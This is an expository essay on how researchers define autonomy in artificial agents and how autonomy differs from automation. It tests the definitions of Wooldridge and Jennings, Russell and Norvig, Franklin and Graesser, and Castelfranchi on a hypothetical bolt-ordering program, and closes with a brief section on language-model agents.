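# What Makes an Artificial Agent Autonomous: Definitions, Degrees, and the Difference from Automation

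## What do people mean when they call an artificial agent autonomous?

In artificial intelligence, an autonomous agent is a program or robot that acts towards a goal without a person directing each step. Researchers agree on little beyond that rough description. Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998), in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, call autonomy a "difficult concept to pin down precisely". Some researchers call a program autonomous because nobody supervises it, some because it learns, some because it needs nobody's help, and some because it sets its own goals. A program can have any one of these properties without the others.

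An agent is something that acts towards a goal, and its environment is whatever it acts on and gets information from. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Russell and Norvig (1995) describe an agent as taking in information through sensors and acting through effectors. A person has eyes and hands, a robot has cameras and motors, and a program has data coming in and going out. A goal is a state of affairs that the agent acts to bring about, such as a shelf with enough bolts on it. For Russell and Norvig, the goal need not appear inside the machine and can be the measure outside observers use to judge its performance, which is why it makes sense to speak of a thermostat's goal.

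Goals are usually linked as means and ends. Someone who wants bolts on the shelf (the end) orders them from a supplier (the means), and placing the order becomes a smaller goal with means of its own. An agent delegates when it relies on another's action as part of its own plan, as when a workshop owner hands the ordering to a clerk or a program. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, collected about a dozen definitions of "agent" and traced them to two ordinary uses of the word: one who acts, and one who acts in another's place with permission. Most artificial agents are agents in both senses. Much of the difficulty about autonomy arises because whoever acts on another's behalf is working at least partly towards that other's ends.

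The word "autonomous" comes from the Greek *autos*, self, and *nomos*, law. Omicini (2018), in *Frontiers of Autonomous Systems*, quotes an Oxford dictionary that gives two different modern meanings, self-government and freedom from external control. Philosophers who write about personal autonomy mean self-government by a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains that they try to work out why influences such as brainwashing and addiction undermine it when other influences do not. Many of them look for an answer in whether the person endorses her own motives on reflection, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*. The technical uses of the word do not require a machine to reflect in this way.

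### A program that buys bolts

Suppose a workshop uses bolts every day, and its owner has a program keep them in stock. The program runs all the time, reads the number of bolts on the shelf from a sensor, and places orders without asking anyone. It could come in four versions.

- Version A orders 100 bolts whenever stock falls below 20.
- Version B has instructions never to run out and to spend under 500 a month. It chooses the supplier, the amount and the time of each order.
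- Version C does what B does, and also revises its methods from experience. If one supplier keeps delivering late, C starts to order from that supplier earlier, or stops using it.
- Version D has standing drives towards thrift and security of supply, and it forms goals that nobody set. It might, for instance, take up the goal of selling surplus stock.

Version A is automation in the plainest sense, a machine carrying out a task by a rule someone fixed in advance. It may also be autonomous, depending on how autonomy is defined.

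### Acting without supervision

In its least demanding use, "autonomous" means working without direct supervision. In *Intelligent agents*, a survey of the field, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) wrote that autonomous agents work without direct intervention by people or other agents and have "some kind of control" over their actions and internal state, meaning whatever the program currently holds in memory. Other papers of the 1990s repeated this wording almost unchanged. Wooldridge and Jennings compare an agent to a running process that keeps its state private and communicates by messages, so other programs can send it requests but cannot change its memory directly.

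Autonomy is only one of four properties on their list. The others are social ability (communicating with other agents), reactivity (responding in good time to changes in the environment) and pro-activeness (taking the initiative in pursuit of goals). Because pro-activeness is listed separately, a system can be autonomous in their sense without ever taking the initiative. Their description of autonomy does not cover learning or where an agent's goals come from. They even mention that some researchers also attribute "benevolence" to agents, meaning that an agent always tries to do what it is asked.

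Wooldridge and Jennings do not explain what "some kind of control" means in their definition. They cite the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, whose own account is much more detailed. Their later roadmap, written with Katia Sycara, shows that control over one's actions does not require a choice among several responses. It uses nearly the same definition and gives examples of systems that meet it: thermostats, nuclear reactor controllers, and a small Unix program that displays an icon when new mail arrives. The three researchers decline to call these systems agents because they lack flexibility, but do not deny that they are autonomous. By that standard, version A is also autonomous, although it has only one response.

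### Learning from experience

Russell and Norvig call a system autonomous "to the extent that its behavior is determined by its own experience". In their sense, a system is less autonomous the more it relies on knowledge that its designer built in. They note in a footnote that people also use the word in the supervision sense, calling a machine such as a land vehicle autonomous when no human has immediate control of it, but they say their own sense is stronger.

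Russell and Norvig illustrate the point with a clock. Suppose the manufacturer knew that the clock's owner would fly to Australia on a certain date, and built in a mechanism to reset the hands at the right moment. The clock would show the correct time, but "the intelligence seems to belong to the clock's designer". Their second example is a program that looks up every move in a table prepared in advance. For chess the table would need about 35 to the power of 100 entries, so nobody could build it, but they also object that such an agent would have no autonomy at all. The designer has already worked out every response, and if the environment changed unexpectedly the agent could not adapt.

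The two examples are not entirely consistent. Russell and Norvig first say that an agent lacks autonomy if its actions rest so completely on built-in knowledge that it "need pay no attention to its percepts", which are whatever its sensors deliver. The table-driven agent looks up its whole history of percepts, yet they still give it zero autonomy. Version A likewise reads the shelf sensor, but its designer decided in advance what it would do with the reading. The verdict on the table-driven agent seems the better guide to what they meant, because a later edition of *Intelligent Agents* emphasizes learning. It says that a rational agent should learn what it can to make up for partial or incorrect prior knowledge, and gives the example of a vacuum cleaner that learns to predict where and when new dirt will appear.

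Autonomy in this sense is a matter of degree, and the textbook does not require an agent to be fully autonomous from the start. An agent with no experience and no built-in knowledge could only act at random, so Russell and Norvig recommend giving it some initial knowledge and the ability to learn, much as evolution gives animals reflexes that keep them alive long enough to learn for themselves. They also have an engineering reason to want autonomy, which is that behavior based on built-in assumptions fails when those assumptions no longer hold. A dung beetle, for example, plugs its nest with a ball of dung, and if someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest.

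Russell and Norvig's definition does not depend on whether an agent is supervised. Version C could submit every order to the owner for approval and would still be learning from experience. The definition also does not depend on where the agent's goals come from, since Russell and Norvig want the measure of success to come from outside, "imposed by some authority". An agent could therefore be as autonomous as their definition allows while pursuing only goals that someone else set.

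### Not depending on others

A third group of researchers treats autonomy as independence. On this view, as Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe describe it in *Autonomy*, an agent is autonomous to the degree that it can achieve its goals without intervention, so high dependence means low autonomy. An agent depends on another when it needs the other's actions or resources to reach a goal.

An agent can be unsupervised without being independent. In the bolt example, nobody watches version A, yet it relies entirely on the one supplier its programmer specified. If that supplier closes, A can't get bolts until a person names another. Version B can look for a new supplier, so it depends less on its owner and on any particular firm. But none of the four versions can make bolts, so they all still depend on suppliers as a group. Calling one of them "independent" therefore means little without specifying whom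 it is independent of, a point on which Castelfranchi built his own account.

Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe argue that an agent can depend on another for a particular goal without losing its autonomy, so they don't equate autonomy with independence. That seems right at least for people, since a householder who calls a plumber still runs her own life. Luck and his colleagues still use independence as a practical approximation of autonomy, mostly because it comes in degrees that a designer can measure and adjust.

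### Setting one's own goals

Luck and colleagues instead define autonomy as the ability to generate goals, which they call generative autonomy. They start from the Greek root, which means giving oneself laws, and interpret those laws as rules for living, or goals. An autonomous agent can therefore generate its own goals, choose among them, and adopt other agents' goals when doing so serves its own ends. On this view, an agent either has this ability or lacks it.

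Not every goal that an agent produces counts. Version B may adopt the goal of getting a price from a second supplier, but only as a means to keeping the shelf full within budget, and the owner set both of those requirements. Version D's goal of selling surplus stock is different because it serves no instruction that anyone gave the agent.

The phrase most often associated with this idea, "its own agenda", comes from Franklin and Graesser. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of some environment, senses its surroundings, and keeps acting on them "in pursuit of its own agenda". Its actions must also influence what it will sense later. Luck and d'Inverno, in *Autonomy* (the shorter paper, written without Munroe), cite the phrase to support the view that autonomous agents generate their goals. The original does not support that view, because Franklin and Graesser explain that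 the agenda may consist of evolved drives, as in animals, or of "goals designed in by some other agent", as in software. The agenda is the agent's own because the agent pursues it, wherever it came from. Franklin and Graesser accept that a thermostat therefore satisfies their definition.

Franklin and Graesser mainly wanted their definition to exclude ordinary programs, and their test case was one that calculates a payroll. It takes input and produces output, but it fails the definition because its output would not normally affect what it senses later, and because it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. Version A meets both conditions, because an order placed today raises the count that the sensor reads next week, and the program runs continuously. If the owner had to type in the stock count each evening and start the program by hand, A would be much more like the payroll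 program, even with the same ordering rule. The definition does not require learning, which Franklin and Graesser list as an optional property that defines a subclass of agents. They concede that the class they have defined is probably too large to be useful as it stands, and that a definition of this kind "must fail around the edges".

### Which of the four programs are autonomous?

The table applies each use of the word to the four versions.

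| Use of "autonomous" | A: fixed rule | B: chooses the means | C: also learns | D: forms its own goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No direct intervention, some control (Wooldridge and Jennings) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Own experience over built-in knowledge (Russell and Norvig) | No | Slightly at most | Yes, increasingly | Only if it learns |
| Pursuit of "its own agenda" (Franklin and Graesser) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
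| Independence from others | Low | Higher | Higher still | Depends on the goals it forms |
| Generating its own goals (Luck and colleagues) | No | No | No | Yes |

Many owners who ask for an autonomous purchasing program probably have version B in mind, where they say what they want and leave the rest to the machine. Yet none of the three short definitions from the 1990s clearly separates B from A. Wooldridge and Jennings would call both autonomous, and so would Franklin and Graesser. Russell and Norvig would credit A with no autonomy and B with very little, since B responds to current prices by methods that its designer fixed. One could argue that their view gives B somewhat more, because they suggest that an agent that reasons can avoid the drawbacks of the lookup table. Jennings and colleagues would describe the difference between A and B as one of flexibility, which they treat as a separate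 requirement for being an agent. Franklin and Graesser likewise list "flexible", meaning that the actions are not scripted, separately from "autonomous".

The four versions also do not increase steadily in autonomy. Once D decides to sell surplus bolts, it needs buyers, which A never did, so forming its own goal has made it more dependent on others. D also need not learn, since its drives and its methods for turning them into goals and orders could stay fixed permanently. If an owner replaced C with a D that did not learn, the new program would be more autonomous by the standard of Luck and colleagues but less autonomous by that of Russell and Norvig.

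## How does an autonomous system differ from an automatic one?

Most engineers would call version A of the bolt program, with its one fixed rule, automatic rather than autonomous. But Wooldridge and Jennings would call it autonomous, and so would Franklin and Graesser, so neither definition separates autonomy from automation. Researchers have proposed several further criteria to draw that boundary. Two familiar machines, along with the bolt programs, help to test them. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is colder than the set temperature and off when it is warm enough. A driverless metro starts and stops its trains, works the doors and keeps a safe distance between trains.

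On most accounts, a machine needs more than the absence of an operator to be autonomous. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *autonomous systems report* describes automatic systems as carrying out fixed functions without an operator, such as a lift, which once had an attendant. Autonomous systems adapt, learn and make decisions. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2016) likewise classes most of the technology in cars, homes and factories as automation. It defines autonomy as the ability to achieve a given goal without human input while following rules that constrain the system's behavior. A thermostat that holds a room at 20 degrees meets that definition, but it fails the paper's second requirement, that the system cope with "dynamic, uncertain, and unanticipated environments". It is hard to say what a machine must have in order to cope with something its designer did not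 anticipate.

### Following rules and making them

As Luck and colleagues summarize Steels's view in *When are robots intelligent autonomous agents?* (1995), an autonomous system is an automatic system that can also form and adapt its behavior while it operates in its environment. On this view, traditional AI programs and most robots of the time were automatic but not autonomous, because they were not independent of their designers' control. "Control" here presumably means that the designer had already decided how the robot would respond, since it can't mean that the designer was steering.

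Other researchers apply the test to the rules behind the behavior. In *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents*, Tim Smithers argues that biology, philosophy, ethics and law share one underlying notion of autonomy, which is making laws for oneself. Omicini reports a similar idea from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, for whom autonomous systems specify their own rules of behavior and do not simply convert input instructions into output. The thermostat regulates itself by correcting any drift from the set temperature, but someone else chose both that temperature and the rule for returning to it.

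Whether version B counts as autonomous depends on whether the test concerns behavior or rules. B places orders that nobody wrote down in advance, so in one sense it forms its own behavior, but its method of comparing suppliers never changes. Only version C revises its methods, so only C passes the stricter test, which concerns rules. *From Automation to Autonomous Systems*, a paper on law and accountability, draws the line in the same place. It links the shift from automation to autonomy with machine learning, meaning algorithms that can define or modify the rules by which they make decisions.

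Even C might not fully meet Steels's definition of an intelligent autonomous agent, which drew on biology. Steels related intelligence to whether a system's behavior contributes to its own maintenance, and C keeps the shelf full but does nothing to keep itself running.

### Five criteria and five machines

Writers on robotics often define "automatic" and "autonomous" by contrast. An automatic system has a limited set of precise tasks, does not learn, cannot take up new goals and is easy to predict. An autonomous system pursues broader goals, adapts to its surroundings and is less predictable. Some add that an automatic system has a supervisor and an autonomous one mostly doesn't, but a lift is automatic and runs without one. The table shows whether the remaining contrasts hold, along with another about the purpose of instructions.

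| Criterion | Thermostat | Driverless metro | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no fixed procedure | No | No | No | Partly | Largely |
| Learns or adapts its methods | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Is hard to predict | No | Rarely | No | Somewhat | More so |
| Chooses among goals | No | No | No | Possibly | Possibly |
| Understands the purpose of an instruction | No | No | No | No | No |

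The metro shows that a fixed procedure can be complex. No two days of service are identical, because trains wait for obstructed doors and slow down when the train ahead is late. The software is far more complicated than version A. Still, its designers chose the response to each of these situations beforehand, and in a situation they did not consider, the train can only stop and wait for staff. *Autonomous Systems* (2018), which compares a thermostat, an automatic train shuttle, two game-playing robots and a robot car, helps to explain why complexity is a poor guide to autonomy. It divides autonomy into perception, reflection, goal management, planning and self-adaptation. A metro could perceive its surroundings very well and still do no planning of its own.

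Learning is the most popular criterion. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2003), in *From Automaticity to Autonomy*, consider an agent more than automatic when it can perform reasoned actions based on adaptation and learning. Their criterion combines reasoning and learning, but an agent can have one without the other. B reasons about prices and delivery dates but doesn't learn. A thermostat that records when a household gets up and starts heating the house a little earlier learns, but does little that could be called reasoning. Neither clearly meets the criterion, whereas C does.

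*Autonomous Industrial Management via Reinforcement Learning* (2019) goes further, arguing that a system is autonomous only if it has an interactive learning mechanism and can improve itself. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score and gradually favors the actions that score well. This leaves open whether the system must keep learning once it is in use. Suppose a manufacturer trains a warehouse robot this way in simulation and then ships it with learning switched off. Nobody wrote the robot's responses by hand, but after delivery they are as fixed as the metro's. Steels's requirement that a system adapt while operating would exclude this robot. Excluding it seems better if we want autonomy because the world may change after delivery, although a robot that has practiced in enough simulated warehouses may cope with a new one anyway.

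### Does autonomy require unpredictability?

In *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991) give the most direct argument against the common practice of distinguishing autonomous machines from automatic ones by whether they may surprise their owners. A system is deterministic if its present state and its inputs fix everything it does next. Covrigaru and Lindsay begin by asking why people are more willing to see a mind in a dog, which can't play chess, than in a chess computer that beats nearly everyone at a difficult intellectual task. They think the difference is autonomy, and they ask what the dog has that makes it autonomous and that the computer lacks.

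Covrigaru and Lindsay reject the idea that the dog is autonomous because its behavior is undetermined. On what they call the standard scientific view, dogs are physical systems too, and physical systems are deterministic in principle. They note that quantum processes are an exception, but scientists generally assume these make no difference at the scale of animals and computers. Chaotic systems are unpredictable in practice but still obey deterministic laws. If the dog is both autonomous and deterministic, autonomy cannot require indeterminism.

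The argument assumes that animal behavior is deterministic, a premise that Covrigaru and Lindsay admit many people reject. It also doesn't refute the weaker claim that an autonomous system must be unpredictable in practice, whether or not it is deterministic.

The bolt programs give reasons to doubt the weaker claim as well. Suppose the designer of version A adds a random number generator, so that the program reorders at 20 bolts on some days and at 35 on others. The owner can no longer predict the orders, but the program has gained no control over anything. Suppose the owner of version B knows all the suppliers' prices and delivery times. She could often predict B's next order exactly, and B would still be choosing the supplier. Predictability also depends on who is predicting, since the programmer who wrote B would find it less surprising than the owner does.

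Unpredictability is better treated as a symptom of autonomy. A system will be hard to predict if it responds to many features of its surroundings that the observer can't see, or if it learns and the observer doesn't know its history. Covrigaru and Lindsay similarly write that the attributes of autonomous systems give them "the appearance of nondeterminism".

### Choosing among goals

Covrigaru and Lindsay explain the difference between the dog and the chess computer by pointing out that the computer has only one thing to do. They grant that it has the goal of winning, but it cannot choose between playing chess and doing something else.

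To make this precise, they adapt a definition from the AI researcher Allen Newell. A goal is a pair $G = (s_c, S_f)$, where $s_c$ is the system's current state and $S_f$ is a set of final states that does not yet include $s_c$. When version A has 15 bolts on the shelf, $s_c$ is 15 and $S_f$ contains every count of 20 or more. The goal ends when the system reaches $S_f$. They call this an achievable goal and give the example of a mother asking her child to wash the dishes in the sink.

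Some goals don't end this way. If a butler tells a new maid to make sure there are always clean dishes in the cabinet, her task starts again whenever the cabinet runs low. Covrigaru and Lindsay call such goals homeostatic. They concede that Newell's definition does not strictly cover all of them, because sometimes the aim is to stay inside the set of final states. The thermostat and version A both have homeostatic goals.

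On their account, an autonomous system must have several top-level goals, some of them homeostatic, and be able to select which to pursue at a given time. A top-level goal is one the system could pursue independently, not as a step towards something else. They don't count choosing among subgoals as evidence of autonomy, because any problem-solving program does that. The system also need not have invented its goals. A person who chooses between staying in to watch television and going to the movies decides autonomously even if both options already existed. *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024) takes the opposite view, that agents generate their own goals, while a control system's goals come from its design or from a process of selection.

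This criterion separates A from B, which none of the short definitions from the 1990s clearly did. Version A has one goal, while version B has two that can conflict: never to run out and to spend under 500 a month. If B has spent 480 by the 25th and the shelf is nearly empty, it has to compromise on one of them. If the designer specified that the budget always comes first, B only follows a priority rule, much as the metro always puts the distance between trains before the timetable. If B weighs the harm of a late job against the harm of overspending, it makes a choice of the kind Covrigaru and Lindsay describe. The table has "possibly" because we can't tell from the description of B which is the case.

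The criterion may also admit too much. Covrigaru and Lindsay use Unix, an operating system that can run many programs at once, to show that a system can acquire goals without being autonomous. Each user who starts a program gives Unix a new goal, and they say most people would agree that it is not autonomous. But Unix also decides which of these unrelated programs to run next, which seems to be a choice among independent goals. Covrigaru and Lindsay could point to the rest of their list of ten characteristics, all of which come in degrees. These include a variety of complex responses and the ability to remain viable in a changing environment. Choice among goals would then be part of the evidence for autonomy rather than a test on its own.

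### Understanding what an instruction is for

Some military definitions require an autonomous system to understand the intent behind an order. The metro does not meet this requirement. Suppose its trains are programmed to stop at every station, and one station is on fire. A human driver knows that trains stop so that passengers can get on and off safely, and would go through without stopping. The automatic train would stop unless a designer had planned for fires or someone in the control room intervened.

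Version C also fails, even though it learns. Its owner set the budget of 500 because she needs cash for the rent. C finds a supplier that charges 490 this month and another 300 next month, and it places the order because this satisfies her literal instruction. C might learn from experience that the supplier delivers on time, but nothing in that experience would teach it about the rent.

An agent that can't work out the purpose of its instructions might still recognize when they conflict. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* treats this as a central problem for the field. A system has to notice when it can't reach a goal without breaking one of its rules, and then fail gracefully. At the end of an expensive month, B could do this by asking the owner whether she would rather overspend or run out. This requires much less than understanding the purpose of the instructions, and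 a designer could build it with existing methods.

### Is the difference only in the description?

A general objection to all these criteria is that every program executes rules. Version C appears to change its methods, but it does so by a formula its designer wrote, and it can't depart from that formula any more than A can order 101 bolts. In *Autonomy & Artificiality*, Boden describes a popular form of this objection, that computers are capable only of automatic behavior, whether they follow a sequence of instructions or run a neural network.

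A little notation shows how much depends on the description. Let $x_t$ be the information that reaches the program at time $t$ and $a_t$ the order it places. Version A computes

$$a_t = f(x_t).$$

Version C also has a memory $m_t$, which holds what it has learned about suppliers, and a second rule $g$ for updating that memory:

$$a_t = f(x_t, m_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = g(m_t, x_t, a_t).$$

Neither $f$ nor $g$ ever changes. C follows a fixed procedure, as A does, if $m_t$ counts as data, but it rewrites its procedure after every delivery if $m_t$ counts as part of the procedure. Both descriptions are accurate, so the objection is right that inspecting the code will not settle which is the true one.

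Covrigaru and Lindsay accept this, writing that autonomy is "a property of a description of a system" and does not exist independently of observers. Some descriptions are still far more useful than others to a person who has to deal with the system, so the choice between them isn't arbitrary. According to *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020), a thermostat's behavior is so simple that there is no benefit in viewing it in terms of goals and beliefs. The same is true of version A. An owner who knows about the threshold of 20 can predict every order, and she learns nothing more from hearing that A "wants" a full shelf.

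To predict C's next order from $f$ and $g$, she would have to work through the complete record of past deliveries. It is much easier to predict the order from knowing that C is trying to keep the shelf full for under 500 and has come to treat one supplier as unreliable. She can also change what C does by giving it a new budget and letting it work out the consequences, whereas somebody has to edit the threshold to change what A does. Covrigaru and Lindsay similarly say that autonomous entities can learn and be taught, but need not be programmed.

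This reply shows that the distinction has practical content, but it doesn't show that the content is autonomy. A chess program is also easiest to predict by assuming that it wants to win, and Covrigaru and Lindsay deny that it is autonomous. A description in terms of goals seems to be a mark of agency in general, so the criteria of learning or choice among goals are needed to distinguish autonomous agents from other agents. Smithers says that robotics uses "autonomous" for distinctions that other existing terms make better and more precisely. So if someone means that C adapts and A doesn't, "adaptive" is the clearer word.

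### Language models in workflows and in agents

Developers who build software around language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) commonly distinguish workflows from agents, though the same model can be used in either. In a workflow, ordinary code fixes the order of the steps and calls the model for some of them. A workflow for buying bolts might read the shelf sensor, have the model extract prices from suppliers' emails, pick the lowest price by a formula, and have the model write the order. In an agent, the model receives the goal and a set of tools, such as web search, email and a payment account. It chooses an action, reads the result and chooses the next action, until it determines that the task is finished.

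Whether a system follows a fixed procedure is a fairly good test of whether it is automatic or autonomous. The agent runs inside a fixed loop that passes the model's choices to the tools and the results back to the model, but the loop does not determine whether the agent searches for a new supplier or writes to the old one. Unpredictability is a poor test, because developers can make a model's wording more random with a single setting without changing the steps a workflow follows.

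On a strict reading, *Autonomous Industrial Management via Reinforcement Learning* might exclude both arrangements because it requires learning. A model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, usually stay fixed while people use it. But an agent that reads an email about a late delivery, makes a note and avoids that supplier next time has adapted its behavior while operating, which is what Steels asked for. In the notation above, the notes are part of $m_t$. Requiring a choice among goals also excludes many agents, since an agent with a single task from its user chooses only among subgoals. An agent that looks after a workshop's stock, invoices and deliveries all day, and decides which needs attention first, has a better claim to autonomy.

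Language models differ most from the older machines in how they handle the purpose of an instruction. If the owner explains that she needs cash for the rent, a capable model can infer that a bill of 300 next month is a problem, although testing is needed to show whether it does so reliably. In the workflow, if the model made that inference only at the step that writes the order, it would be too late to change the supplier, because the formula has already picked one.

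A developer can read the workflow's code and list every sequence of steps it could take. The agent's code shows little more than the loop, so she has to run trials, read the logs and decide in advance which tools the agent may use and how much it may spend. Both the agent and the workflow's model can be accurately described as only performing arithmetic on their parameters, but that description doesn't help anyone manage either system.

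## What is an agent autonomous from, and what guarantees it? Castelfranchi's account

Castelfranchi (1995) argued in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* that autonomy is a relation between an agent and whatever it is autonomous from. Calling an agent autonomous without saying from what is a little like calling a town far away without saying from where. Whether a system learns or chooses among its goals, by contrast, is a question about the system alone. Castelfranchi also looked for the "guarantees" of the title, which are the features of an agent's architecture (the way its parts fit together) that secure its autonomy.

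### Autonomous from whom, about what, and when?

Castelfranchi (2011) sets out autonomy as a relation most clearly in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, a lecture on how goals work. X is autonomous from Y, with respect to a goal G, in a context C. Y may be another agent or the physical surroundings, and G may be a single action as well as a goal. A change in any of these can change whether X counts as autonomous.

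Version B of the bolt program, which chooses its own suppliers, gets several verdicts at once.

| B's autonomy from | About | Context | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner | Which supplier to use | Any month | Autonomous |
| The owner | Paying for the order | Any month | Not autonomous, because the money is the owner's |
| The owner | Whether to stock bolts at all | Any month | Not autonomous, because the owner set that goal |
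| One supplier | Getting bolts | Three firms sell the right size | Largely autonomous, because B can go to the others |
| The same supplier | Getting bolts | The other two firms have closed | Not autonomous |

So "Is B autonomous?" has no single answer on this account, whereas for Luck and d'Inverno an agent either is autonomous or isn't.

Castelfranchi subdivided the relation further in a commentary in *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (2012), a collection edited by Duch, Tan and Franklin. He wrote that an agent may be autonomous in perceiving or planning without being free to act. If version C has to submit every order for approval, it is autonomous from its owner in planning orders but not in placing them. He thought this breakdown would also show which components of an agent make it autonomous.

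Another contributor to the collection, Antonio Chella, describes a robot called EcoBot that refuels itself by finding insects and converting them into energy. Chella considers this a real case of autonomy in a physical sense. In Castelfranchi's terms, the robot is autonomous from people about its energy supply but depends on insects being nearby.

### How can behavior be autonomous if every action has an outside cause?

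Everything a program does follows from some input, so why doesn't the input control it? Castelfranchi calls this the "Descartes problem". The name probably comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who used it for the puzzle that what people say usually suits their circumstances, yet those circumstances don't seem to cause it.

Castelfranchi's answer is that a stimulus affects an agent's behavior only through the agent's goals and its beliefs, meaning the information it holds and acts on as true. The agent works out what the stimulus means for its goal and acts only if the goal is not already satisfied. Castelfranchi calls this "cognitive reactivity". The agent is still reacting to the world, but in a sense the stimulus for its action is now internal.

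Suppose the shelf sensor reads zero at three in the morning, an hour after it read 400. Version A orders 100 bolts. A more capable program could conclude that the sensor has failed, since nobody was in the workshop, and order nothing. If the sensor correctly reads 15 but a delivery is due at eight, a program that expects the delivery can also order nothing. Castelfranchi particularly emphasizes this kind of anticipation, because the agent is responding to something that doesn't exist yet.

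A formula makes the claim exact. With $x_t$ for the input and $a_t$ for the action, as before, let $b_t$ be the agent's beliefs and $G$ its goals. Then

$$b_{t+1} = u(b_t, x_t), \qquad a_t = h(b_{t+1}, G).$$

The rule $u$ updates beliefs, and the rule $h$ chooses an action. The input appears only in $u$, so it can affect the action only by changing what the agent believes. Two agents with different beliefs or goals can therefore receive the same input and do different things.

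The agent's behavior still has outside causes, because its beliefs came from earlier inputs and a designer may have written both rules. But the agent gains autonomy from the current stimulus. That is probably all anyone should want, since Covrigaru and Lindsay argue that a deterministic system can be autonomous.

It is less clear whether simple devices are autonomous from their environment. Castelfranchi excludes agents that only pair stimuli with responses, arguing that they contain no representation of a goal. But he also counts the set-point of a feedback device as an internal goal, and a thermostat has a set-point. However, a thermostat cannot check whether a reading is accurate or predict a change in temperature. Autonomy from the environment therefore seems to be a matter of degree, depending on how much processing occurs between input and action, although Castelfranchi describes it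 as something simple devices lack entirely.

### Choosing the means and having the ends

Unlike sensors, other agents may be trying to control the agent. Castelfranchi's *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* distinguishes "weak" social action, which is based on beliefs about another agent's mind, from "strong" social action, which is based on goals about it. For example, a program takes weak social action when it predicts a supplier's next price, and the supplier takes strong social action by writing to the program to give it the goal of buying more bolts. Social autonomy is autonomy from others who try to influence the agent as this supplier does.

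Castelfranchi distinguishes two kinds of social autonomy. An agent with executive autonomy can choose the means to a goal that someone else has set, while one with motivational autonomy has goals of its own. He regards motivational autonomy as the deep or true form. In his 2012 commentary, he describes an agent that lacks it as "executing" orders, with some freedom only about when to act and what means to use, a description that fits Version B almost exactly.

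Having one's own goals doesn't mean having invented them all. Castelfranchi's 2011 lecture lists several places that goals can come from:

- evolution or a designer may provide them at the start;
- the agent may learn them;
- it may discover them by reasoning about means to an end;
- it may adopt them from others.

In *Cognitivizing "Norms"*, Castelfranchi (2013) argues that a rule can give an agent a new goal. He objects to theories which assume that all of an agent's goals are inner desires and that rules only remove some of the options. For example, a shopkeeper who learns that the law requires purchase records now has a reason to keep a filing cabinet, though she never wanted one.

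Motivational autonomy depends on how an agent comes to have another's goal. Suppose the owner tells a clerk to spend under 500 a month. The clerk could ignore her. If he complies, he has a motive, such as keeping his job, and Castelfranchi counts such orders as adopted goals. When the owner types the same figure into version B, it simply becomes B's limit. Castelfranchi classes goals written in from outside separately because they involve "no real choice" and no adoption. Even if the clerk and the program placed identical orders all year, only the clerk would have motivational autonomy from the owner.

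### Dependence

An agent that chooses its own goals may still be unable to reach them alone. In *Foundations for interaction*, Castelfranchi, Cesta and Miceli (1993) claimed that any theory of how autonomous agents interact needs a theory of how they depend on one another. Frasheri, Cürüklü and Ekström built simulated agents on this theory for *Analysis of Perceived Helpfulness in Adaptive Autonomous Agent Populations*. As they explained, its central idea is that if an agent lacks the ability, knowledge or resources for a task and relies on another agent to provide them, it is not autonomous from that agent with respect to the task.

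A semi-formal version appears in Falcone and Castelfranchi's *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022). A task $\tau = (\alpha, g)$ pairs an action $\alpha$ with the goal $g$ that it brings about. $\text{Pow}(X, \tau, c, t)$ means that agent X has the power to carry out the task in context $c$ at time $t$, and $\text{LoPow}$ means that it lacks this power. Then X depends on Y for the task when

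$$\text{ObjDep}(X, Y, \tau, c, t) = \text{LoPow}(X, \tau, c, t) \wedge \text{Pow}(Y, \tau, c, t).$$

In words, X can't do it and Y can. "Obj" stands for "objective" because the relation holds whether or not either agent knows about it.

Suppose program B's goal is to have 200 bolts on the shelf by Friday. B can't make bolts, so it depends on a supplier that can. But B can compare prices and choose a firm without its owner's help, so it doesn't depend on her for that. B can therefore be autonomous from its owner and dependent on a supplier in the same transaction, because the two judgments concern different agents and different tasks.

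Falcone and Castelfranchi define an agent's power by its degree of ability, a number between 0 and 1 that gives its chance of succeeding at the task. The agent has the power if this number is above a high threshold and lacks it if the number is below a low one. Between the two thresholds, its power is uncertain. They also count an agent as dependent when it has the means to do the task but finds them less convenient to use than someone else's. A workshop with a lathe that could make bolts at ten times the shop price would still depend on its supplier. This makes the notion of dependence very broad, since it would include most people's reliance on a baker they could do without.

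Dependence on several agents takes different forms:

- If three firms sell the right bolt, B needs only one of them. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this OR-dependence.
- If B needs both a supplier and a separate carrier, it has an AND-dependence, and either firm can stop the delivery.
- If the supplier needs a carrier in order to deliver, then B depends indirectly on the carrier. If the supplier needs a bank to finance its new offices, B doesn't depend on the bank, because the loan has nothing to do with B's goal.

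By the definition, B depends on each of the three firms individually, since each can do what B can't. Yet none of them has much power over B. How much B's autonomy suffers therefore depends on the whole pattern of dependence among the agents rather than on any single pair.

In *Founding Autonomy*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) treat an agent as always either autonomous from others or dependent on them for a given resource and goal. There seems to be a third possibility. If an agent needs a bolt that nobody makes any more, it can't get the bolt, but it doesn't depend on anyone for it, because nobody else has the power to provide it either. It would be odd to call the agent autonomous about a goal it can't achieve. The definition works better if autonomy about a goal also requires the power to achieve it.

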